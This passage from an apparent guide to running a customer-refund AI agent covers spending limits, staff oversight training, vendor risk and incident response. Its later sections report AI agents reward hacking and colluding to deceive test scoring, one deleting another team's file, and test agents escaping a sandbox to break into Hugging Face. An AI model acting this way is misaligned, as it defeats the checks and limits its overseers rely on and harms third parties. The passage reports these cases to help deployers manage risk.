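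Tight spending limits are easier to justify for an agent running unattended, where the extra money may buy nothing, than for engineers trying out new tools at a large company. The chief executive of the software company Maxio caught an agent that had wasted about $1,000 in tokens over a weekend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). Some people think companies shouldn't ration AI at all. Cohen (2026) argues in *Our AI agent experience* that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind, which is a reasonable argument against tight limits on those engineers.

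### Limits per task, per agent and per day

A spending limit on each task is the best protection against loops. A refund that got stuck for 400 steps would cost about $320 in uncached tokens, but a $2 limit would stop the agent after 28 steps, nearly three times as many as a normal refund needs. A task limit doesn't help if a fault creates too many tasks. If the shop's software reopened 10,000 old complaints, handling them at the normal 31 cents each would cost $3,100.

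A daily limit contains that kind of fault. The refund agent normally uses about $124 of tokens a day, so a limit of $250 leaves room for a busy day. But everything stops when the agent reaches the limit. Someone who sent hundreds of long, false complaints could use up the budget by noon and leave real customers waiting. The shop should send alerts well before the limit, as Uber does, and name a person who can raise it.

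A monthly budget for each agent stops one agent from using money meant for the others. If the refund agent shared a budget with a market-research agent, a loop in the research could use up the budget and halt refunds. But a monthly budget is slow to stop a fault, which could spend all of it in a weekend. The shop needs all three limits, and the task limit is the one to set first.

The agent shouldn't choose its own limit. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their token use before starting, the predictions correlated weakly with actual use (0.39 at best) and were consistently too low. A better method is to set the limit above the cost of processing nearly all successful refunds in shadow mode. The software should also estimate the cost of each call before sending it, because a single call with a huge tool result could exceed the limit.

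Stopping an expensive attempt and starting again can sometimes save money. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding for $1, a 10% chance of succeeding for $100 and a 10% chance of failing for $100. Letting every attempt finish would cost about $23 per success, while stopping each at $1 and trying again would cost $1.25. This works only if the expensive attempts were bad luck. If the task itself is hard, the next attempt will probably be expensive too, and the retries will incur the rising costs that Huang describes.

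### Stopping halfway through a refund

A spending limit can cause an error if it stops the agent at the wrong moment. Suppose the agent sends an $80 refund request and reaches its limit before it reads the confirmation. The customer has the money, but the complaint is still open and nobody has written to them, so the next agent or employee to pick up the case may pay again.

The simplest protection is to have ordinary code do everything after the agent has chosen a refund, including closing the complaint. This requires no further model calls, so running out of tokens can't interrupt the transaction. Each refund should also have a unique reference, so that the payment system can detect a repeated request and doesn't pay twice.

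Some tasks need the model again after the first action, such as when the agent cancels a replacement and must then choose the right refund. For these, the shop can set a threshold below the spending limit. Once the agent reaches it, the agent may finish what it has begun but start nothing new. With a threshold of $1.50 and a limit of $2, the example agent could still make three more calls. If that isn't enough, the software should pass the case to an employee, like any other escalation.

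An agent that has only overspent on tokens can safely spend a few more cents to finish, but an emergency stop has to take effect immediately. If the agent is paying the wrong people, each further payment adds to the loss, so the shop should stop it at once and sort out the half-finished refunds afterwards.

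## Training staff and preserving their skills

An emergency stop is useful only if the person on duty knows when and how to use it. Companies usually rely on training for this, but an employee can complete a course and still be unable to do the job. Some of the skills needed to supervise an agent may also fade once the agent does most of the work.

### Informed, trained and competent

Employees are informed if someone has told them what the agent does, and trained if someone has taught them to work with it. They are competent if they have recently shown that they can do their part under ordinary conditions. Showing competence requires a test, because an attendance list can prove only that staff took a course.

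IMDA divides users into two groups. People who only interact with an agent, such as the shop's customers, mainly need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may decide, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who use agents in their work also need training in how to instruct the agent, when not to use it and how it commonly fails, for example by getting stuck in a loop after an error.

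Three companies in IMDA's case studies handle this differently. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and money, focuses on informing people. Factsheets for its internal recruitment agent explain that it can compare candidates with a job's requirements but can't make hiring decisions. The agent also gives reasons for each recommendation, which could give users false confidence. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

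X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains its users to recognise particular mistakes its agents may make, such as misreading an unusual career path or missing something about a candidate's communication style in an interview. This training is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because recruiters learn which applications to read again.

The payments company Ant International is trying out a tool that lets employees design agents themselves. They describe a goal in plain language, and the tool drafts a step-by-step procedure for them to correct before it becomes code. In Ant's example, a user with no set procedure asks whether any outgoing connections look like a cyberattack, and the tool proposes how to check. The tool works best when the employee already knows the job, because someone who couldn't have written the procedure may also miss its mistakes.

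None of the three case studies reports testing whether users can catch an agent's mistakes.

### A test for each role

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs direct testing. The shop could apply the same idea to everyone who works with the refund agent, with illustrative pass marks:

| Group | Must be able to | Test |
|---|---|---|
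| Users: staff who pass complaints to the agent | Recognise cases the agent shouldn't handle, and report faults | Sort 20 complaints without sending the agent any that need a person, and report a staged fault to the right colleague |
| Reviewers | Find wrong refunds without rejecting valid ones | Catch at least 35 of 40 planted errors during ordinary shifts, and reject no more than 2% of valid refunds |
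| Agent owner: the head of customer service | Explain the agent's limits and decide when to pause it | State the most the agent can lose in an hour and in a day, and pick out the four of ten proposed changes that need a new review |
| Risk staff | Find hazards in a design | Find at least four of five faults planted in a mock design, such as a token that reaches live data, in half a day |
| Incident responders | Stop the agent and cut off its access | In an unannounced drill on a copy of the system, stop the agent and revoke its payment credential within 15 minutes, then list every unfinished refund |

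The reviewers' test needs both conditions because someone who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors on average would find at least 35 of the 40 about 99% of the time, while one who catches 70% would do so less than 1% of the time. The test is unreliable for reviewers between these rates, since one who catches 85% has a 43% chance of passing. A narrow pass or failure is therefore a reason to test again.

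IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Such a reviewer may be careless or may be the only careful one, so the shop should use planted errors to check who is right.

The responders' drill rehearses the shop's incident procedure and should end with an attempt to make a payment using the old credential. If the payment goes through, the responder has failed the drill, however quickly they pressed the button. Some drills should take place at night, when the most experienced engineer is asleep.

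McKinsey's Rich Isenberg says people need training in kill switches, and that many companies wrongly assume staff will teach themselves. He also says in the same interview that pulling a kill switch can't be a manual decision, because agents act too fast. The two positions are compatible if software stops the agent and people deal with the consequences. The shop should therefore also rehearse an automatic stop, after which the responder has to find out what triggered it and which refunds are unfinished.

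### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has required companies to address their staff's AI literacy since February 2025, but lawmakers weakened the duty in 2026. The original Article 4, as Agent Liability EU quotes it, required providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and states that companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers made the change partly because of the burden on smaller businesses.

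The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026. It covers the company's own staff and contractors who operate an AI system for it, and the measures have to suit people's experience and the system's use. According to 9am.works, guidance from the European Commission says national authorities would begin enforcing Article 4 on 2 August 2026, and that enforcement is more likely if an incident can be traced to a lack of training. A shop in the EU could probably comply with a sensible course and no test, so compliance is weak evidence that its reviewers can spot a wrong refund.

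Article 26 is stricter, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Deployers of these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The 2026 amendments left this duty unchanged but delayed it until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

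An agent that screens job applicants will usually count as high-risk, while the refund agent probably won't. But if a private company's recruitment system is already in use when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. A company that waits until the rules cover its hiring agent could therefore run it for years without showing that anyone can oversee it.

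### Evidence from colonoscopy

IMDA warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from, and that employees may forget how to do critical work by hand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that "Oversight degrades the overseer", which updates Bainbridge's point about factory operators. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine.

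In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had begun using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

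Detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was partly responsible. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the rest even if their skill hadn't declined. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they couldn't adjust for all of them.

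A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, a difference that disappeared after adjustment for patients and other factors.

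This is less reassuring than it seems. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that lost skills may return once people work without AI again. The Polish situation is more relevant to the shop, because employees who normally rely on the agent would have to take over on the first day of a failure, before they had time to recover their skills.

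### Evidence from programmers

A person can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly gave half of 52 programmers an AI assistant while they completed two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. The AI group was not significantly faster. On a quiz that everyone then took without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where both researchers worked. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs.

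The programmers without AI probably learned more because they made more mistakes and had to solve them. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group. How people used the assistant seemed to matter too. Four participants who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have learned more anyway.

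The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterward, so it can't show how skills develop over months. It also used a chat assistant based on an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect because using them requires less participation, but they didn't test this.

Other studies point in a similar direction, with exceptions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked stronger signs of AI use to slower improvement, except among those on elite contest rosters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale of real workplaces, so nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning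 in general.

None of this research directly measures how well people supervise agents. The doctors searched for growths themselves, and the programmers answered a quiz. No one had to judge an agent's proposals for months or stop a failing agent. The results justify testing staff for lost skills, but not assuming a particular rate of decline.

### What training can't fix

If reviewers miss wrong refunds, a manager's natural response is to send them on a course. That may help if they don't know what a wrong refund looks like. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, so new reviewers should meet planted errors in their first week. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends training with cases in which the system is known to be wrong. But several causes of poor oversight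 lie outside the reviewer's control:

- **Too many approvals.** Reviewing all 400 refunds takes ten hours a day, more than one employee's shift. The workload also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems with almost the same accuracy, where one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6% to reach the same reliability. At the shop, that would mean 157 reviews a day instead of 118.
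- **Missing information.** A reviewer who can't see that the shop has already sent a replacement kettle will approve the refund, however good the course was.
- **No real authority.** An employee may be allowed to reject refunds but earn a bonus for clearing the queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding the system must carry no career cost under such targets. The engineer who has to wait for permission to pause the agent has the same problem.
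- **Extra effort.** In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting took more work. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a form, the shop should shorten the form.

The shop can check whether training is the right remedy by giving reviewers two similar sets of planted errors, one in a quiet room with full records and plenty of time, and one during a normal shift. If they catch 95% in the quiet room and 40% on the shift, they already have the skill, and the shop should change the workload, the screen or the targets. If they catch 40% both times, training might help. To find out, the shop could train half the reviewers first and compare the two halves.

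### Practice without the agent

The most direct way to preserve a skill is to keep using it. Suppose a refund complaint takes six minutes by hand, and replacing the agent for a day would take 40 hours of work, or five employees. If each of the five spends four hours a month on real complaints without the agent, their wages for that time come to $7,200 a year at $30 an hour. They would settle about 2,400 complaints a year, which the agent and a reviewer would have handled for about $1.07 each, so the net cost is about $4,600 a year.

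If the only benefit were avoiding $10,000 losses, the practice would have to prevent one about every two years to pay for itself. A stronger reason to practice is to keep the service running when the agent is unavailable. If the agent were down for three days and nobody could do its work, 1,200 customers would be waiting for refunds. A company that could close the service for a few days has less need to pay for practice.

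Staff should practice on some difficult complaints, since easy ones won't prepare them for hard cases. The shop should also block access to the agent during practice instead of just asking staff not to use it. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about a quarter still did in another pilot with stricter warnings.

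No study here shows how often people need to practise. Four hours a month is only a starting point, and the shop should adjust it if staff become slower or make more mistakes without the agent.

New employees need more practice, because they have no earlier skill to preserve. The shop could have them settle complaints by hand for their first four weeks. At half the normal speed, each would handle about 800 complaints, at a net cost of roughly $3,900. After that, they could write down their own decision on some complaints before seeing the agent's proposal. This takes less time than working without the agent and shows whether they can still judge complaints themselves.

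## Depending on vendors for models, tools and agents

The refund agent depends on several other companies, and any of them can fail, change its product or stop selling it. Employees who can settle complaints by hand also protect the shop when that happens.

### The refund agent's suppliers

The latest version of IMDA's framework separates the companies that provide platforms from those that build finished systems on them. With the model developer and the tool providers, that gives the shop four kinds of supplier:

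| Supplier | What it provides | What the shop can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model that reads complaints and generates the next step | When the model changes or retires |
| Platform provider | The service that runs the agent and stores its logs | Outages and the security of the servers |
| Tool providers | Payments, parcel tracking and email | What their tools accept and return |
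| System builder | The finished agent, if the shop buys one | Which model, platform and tools the agent uses |

A shop that buys a finished agent may have a contract only with the builder, whose suppliers have their own suppliers. Tom's Hardware traces unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for model developers. That breach followed one at the software supplier LiteLLM, which allegedly resulted from a failure at another company.

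The shop has even less control when its agent deals with another company's agent. Suppose the parcel carrier introduces an agent that settles claims for broken kettles directly with the refund agent. Reid and colleagues warn that the interaction itself can then produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

### Outages

Suppose each of the four suppliers is available 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent. The agent needs all four, so it works about 98% of the time (0.995⁴). It's down for about 174 hours a year, long enough to delay some 2,900 refunds.

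A product can also stop working because another company blocks it. In August 2025, Salesforce, which many companies use to keep customer records, stopped the sales chatbot Drift from connecting to its systems after thieves misused the connection. Companies that relied on Drift to pass enquiries to their sales staff lost that link, whether or not the thieves had taken their data.

### A model that changes or never arrives

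On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with users far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. A refund agent with the same fault might pay any customer who insisted.

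A vendor can also drop a model it had planned to release. A company that had designed an agent around GPT-6.1 Astra would have learned only shortly before the planned launch that it needed another model.

### The Drift token theft

The best-documented case of a compromised connection led Salesforce to block Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft. Salesloft held tokens that gave the chatbot access to its customers' other systems. Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told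 The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The warnings were late and incomplete. On 20 August, Salesloft cancelled the Salesforce tokens and asked customers to reconnect, but its notice didn't mention that anyone had stolen them, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, including those for Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

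According to a timeline published by the internet services company Cloudflare (2025), an attacker entered the company's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the theft and three days after Salesloft had cut the connections. It then searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

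Nothing in these accounts suggests that the chatbot's model malfunctioned. The theft would have worked against any software with the same access, just as Railway's lack of an undo feature would have hurt PocketOS no matter who deleted the data. But agents make such thefts more damaging because an agent is useful mainly when it connects to many systems.

Limiting how much data the connection could read might have protected Cloudflare's data, but a faster warning wouldn't have, since the copying was over before Salesloft acted. If the shop's order system lets the agent's token read at most 100 orders an hour, a three-minute theft yields at most 100 orders, or 200 if it runs past the start of a new hour. Cloudflare now replaces the credentials for these connections every week. Weekly replacement would also have made tokens stolen months earlier useless by August.

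### The intrusion at Anthropic

A company can secure its own software well and still be exposed through other companies' software. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal data in under 12 hours through other companies' business software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). A Chinese report based on the *Washington Post*, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives both sides' accounts. Cathedral says that it reached salary details and internal chats about advanced models, and that ordinary software flaws can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

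Anthropic confirms access to limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but says nobody reached customers' conversations or the models. It says Cathedral exaggerated the importance of its findings and broke the rules of the programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

They agree that Cathedral got in through a vendor's product, which is the point that matters most to a deployer. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before trying this route. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the newspaper and concluded that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company switched off the affected software until the vendor confirmed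 a fix. The shop could do the same only if it could manage without the software for a few days.

### Losing access for legal reasons

A customer may have to stop using a vendor's product even when it works. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can prevent military contractors from using a company's products in their defence work. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

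The US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, arguing that the company's ability to influence its models after delivery is itself a security risk. A federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. But in August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

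Whoever is right, a contractor needs to know which of its agents use Claude, including any from vendors that don't advertise their model, and how long each would take to replace. It can't settle the matter by testing its agent more carefully.

### Many agents with one model

Agents that share a model don't have to fail all at once, like the 30 that received the same bad update. Their losses may be only partly correlated. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of one agent's daily loss (how much the loss varies from day to day) and *ρ* the correlation between any two agents' losses. For *N* similar agents, the standard deviation of the average loss per agent is

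*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

With no correlation, 30 agents reduce the variation to 18% of *σ*. With a correlation of 0.2, they reduce it only to 48%, and adding more agents can't bring it below 45%. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor for the worst losses. They add that a widely shared model is an attractive target because each additional agent that uses it may increase an attacker's gain without raising the cost of the attack. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how high a particular company's floor is.

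Clear public cases of agents failing in the same way because of a common origin are hard to find. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be the closest. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's scoring system. But agents that exchange messages can also copy each other, so their common origin may not fully explain what they did.

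Seeing another agent cheat can make an agent much more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although they rarely cheated when working alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Buying models from two vendors may therefore not be enough to stop cheating from spreading if the agents can read each other's work.

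### Why a new model is a new risk

Replacing a model can change how an agent behaves even if its instructions, tools and limits stay the same. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task without doing the task properly. In one scenario, for example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates below are the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

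| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, differ by 55 percentage points, so a vendor's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave. A shop that switched between them to save money could keep the same contract and get a very different agent. If managers judged the agent by how many complaints it closed, the new version might close some without solving them.

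The scores are good evidence of large differences between models, but weak evidence of small ones. Faisal reports that the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models could be partly due to chance. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Two Gemini 4 models were the most resistant to hidden instructions, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

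The shop can't learn from any set of 25 scenarios how often its agent will pay a wrong refund. Gray Swan sensibly keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means buyers can't check how closely the items resemble their own work. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

Cheating is also difficult to count. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes and uses software to detect when an agent exploits them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds. The shop could use such scores to rule out a model, but it should choose between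 the rest by testing them on its own past complaints.

### Change control

Change control is the set of rules that decide which changes need a new review. IMDA's latest version recommends it because a small change can have an outsized effect in a complex system. The shop could reuse the stages from the agent's original release:

| Change | Example | What the shop does before full use |
|---|---|---|
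| Model | A new version, or another vendor's model | Replay, sandbox, shadow mode and small trial |
| Instructions | A new rule about opened packaging | Replay, with extra complaints about packaging; shadow mode if the rule affects many refunds |
| Tool | The payment provider changes the format of its replies | Sandbox tests of every call and limit, then the small trial |
| Permission | The refund limit rises from $100 to $200 | A test that the new limit holds, a new estimate of the worst day, and a new acceptance of the residual risk |
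| Correction of a typing error in an email | "Recieved" becomes "received" | A record of the change |

The last row matters because people evade a process that treats every change as dangerous. A change that only reduces what the agent can do, such as a lower refund limit, should also take effect at once and be tested afterwards.

These rules don't help if a vendor changes something without notice. The shop can reduce the danger by asking for a fixed model version instead of the newest one, but the vendor may still change the software around the model. The shop runs the nightly test on past complaints to catch such changes.

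The shop's alarm needs a sensible threshold. Suppose the shop tests 200 newly sampled complaints each night and a hidden change raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. If the alarm is set to go off at ten wrong decisions in one night, it will take about 12 nights on average to detect the change, and by then the extra errors could have cost about $7,700. If it is set at six, it will take about two nights, but there will also be a false alarm roughly every two months.

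When the alarm goes off, the shop should require approval for every refund the agent makes. Engineers can then check whether one of their own changes is to blame, return to the previous model version if the vendor still offers it, and ask the vendor what happened. The agent should pay refunds without approval again only after it has passed the tests for a new model. Someone also has to check the refunds it has paid since the last night without an alarm.

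### What to ask for in a contract

A contract can't stop an outage or a theft, but it can decide how soon the shop hears about it and what the shop can do next. The last column is a rough judgement about standard business terms, which vary:

| Term | What the shop should ask for | What a small customer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every tool call with its inputs and results, in a form the shop can export | Usually available if the shop chooses the right product |
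| Notice of changes | Warning before any change to the model, and time to test | Published retirement dates, but rarely personal notice of every change |
| Incident notice | Word within 24 hours of a suspected breach, with a list of credentials to replace | A general promise to notify, but rarely its own deadline |
| Data use | No training on customers' complaints, and deletion after a set period | Often standard in business plans |
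| Liability | Compensation for losses the product causes | Rarely more than a cap linked to the fees it pays |
| Exit | Return of data and logs, deletion of copies, and an end to all access | Export of data, but rarely help with moving |

Vendor contracts are most likely to disappoint on liability. The refund agent uses about $45,000 of tokens a year. If the model vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, a runaway fault in which the agent pays out $80 a second would exceed the cap in less than ten minutes. The shop should therefore treat its own hourly limit as its main protection. Cloudflare took a similar view after the Drift theft: "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use".

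The contract should also record who checks each safeguard. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes incidents during security tests of Anthropic's models at an outside company, Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online. Neither company knew until extra monitoring revealed it. The shop and its system builder could likewise give a test agent a live payment credential without realizing it, so the contract should name the company that checks that test agents are separated from live systems.

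When the shop leaves a vendor, it should do more than cancel the subscription. CyberScoop reports that the Drift theft also affected former customers. The shop should cancel every token itself and confirm that none of them still works. It should also keep its own copy of the agent's instructions, test complaints and logs so that it doesn't have to start again with the next vendor.

### What EU law requires of financial firms

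Banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU can rely on law as well as bargaining. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers the digital services they buy, which would normally include a model or agent that a vendor provides online. A firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties whatever it outsources. It must keep a register of its contracts for these services and assess a supplier before signing, including whether it is becoming too dependent on one company.

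DORA also requires the contracts to cover matters such as where the supplier processes data, how the firm gets its data back and what help it receives after an incident. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must also include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a transition period when the contract ends. The firm must have an exit plan for these services and test it.

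Even a small bank can cite the law when it asks a vendor for audit rights, which makes the request hard to dismiss. The bank still needs change control, because the law doesn't specify how to judge whether a new model is safe. The refund shop has no such law to cite, but it could ask whether the vendor will extend the terms it already offers to banks.

### When a second supplier is worth the cost

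A second model protects the shop only against losing the first. Both models may run on the same cloud service, and both need the same payment provider. Each extra vendor also adds a connection that an attacker could take over.

Suppose an engineer costs $500 a day and spends two days a month keeping the second model ready, and the shop tests it each week on 200 complaints at 31 cents each. The second model then costs about $15,200 a year. If the main model is down for 44 hours a year, handling refunds by hand during that time adds about $1,400 in wages. If the shop also loses the model for 60 days once every five years, for legal or other reasons, that adds an average of about $9,300 a year. The second model would therefore cost more than the roughly $10,700 a year it saves.

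A cheaper arrangement is to choose a replacement in advance and test it twice a year without keeping it ready to take over. Trying 1,000 complaints five times in each test, plus four days of an engineer's time, costs about $5,100 a year. If this shortens the 60-day gap to 20 days, it saves about $6,200 a year. The gain is small and the numbers are invented, but the shop also avoids having to choose an untested model in a hurry.

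A company that can't fall back on its staff during an outage may save money by keeping a second model ready. If an outage costs $10,000 a day, 44 hours of outages a year cost about $18,000, more than keeping the second model ready. Such a company should also send the second model a small share of real work every week, because an unused backup may fail when it is needed.

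## Detecting, containing and learning from incidents

A backup model helps the shop when a vendor fails, but not when the agent is running smoothly and paying the wrong people. Someone then has to notice the mistake, stop the agent, repair the harm and find the cause. How fast they do this depends mostly on decisions the shop made months earlier.

### Incidents, near misses, malfunctions and breaches

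An incident is an event in which an agent's action, or failure to act, caused harm or breached its limits. Three related terms overlap with it:

| Term | Meaning | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | An event that would have been an incident if a control or luck hadn't prevented it | The agent requests a wrong refund, and an employee cancels it during the two-hour hold. This is a near miss unless the customer has already had an email promising the money. |
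| Malfunction | The agent or its software doesn't work as designed | The agent hangs for an hour. This is only a malfunction if customers barely notice, but an incident if the shop misses a legal deadline for refunds. |
| Security breach | Someone gets access that nobody gave them | A hidden instruction in a complaint makes the agent reveal another customer's address. This is both a breach and an incident, although every credential was valid. |

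An incident can happen even when everything works as designed. For example, a shop loses $80 if its agent pays a customer who lied convincingly about a kettle.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database also includes near harm. The shop should record near misses, because they reveal the same hazards as harmful incidents while causing almost no harm.

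Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The shop would do best to count each cause as one incident. If one changed price field makes 400 refunds wrong, that is one incident with 400 wrong refunds. Counting each refund as an incident would make the failure look like 100 days of ordinary mistakes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents worked in a sandbox, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. They escaped through an internal service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the sequence:

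| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service, and an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off; staff on call trace it to a hacking test and advise that they don't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the package service, and they take it offline |
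| 7 July | The tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took 11 days to notice the second escape. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from access to one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

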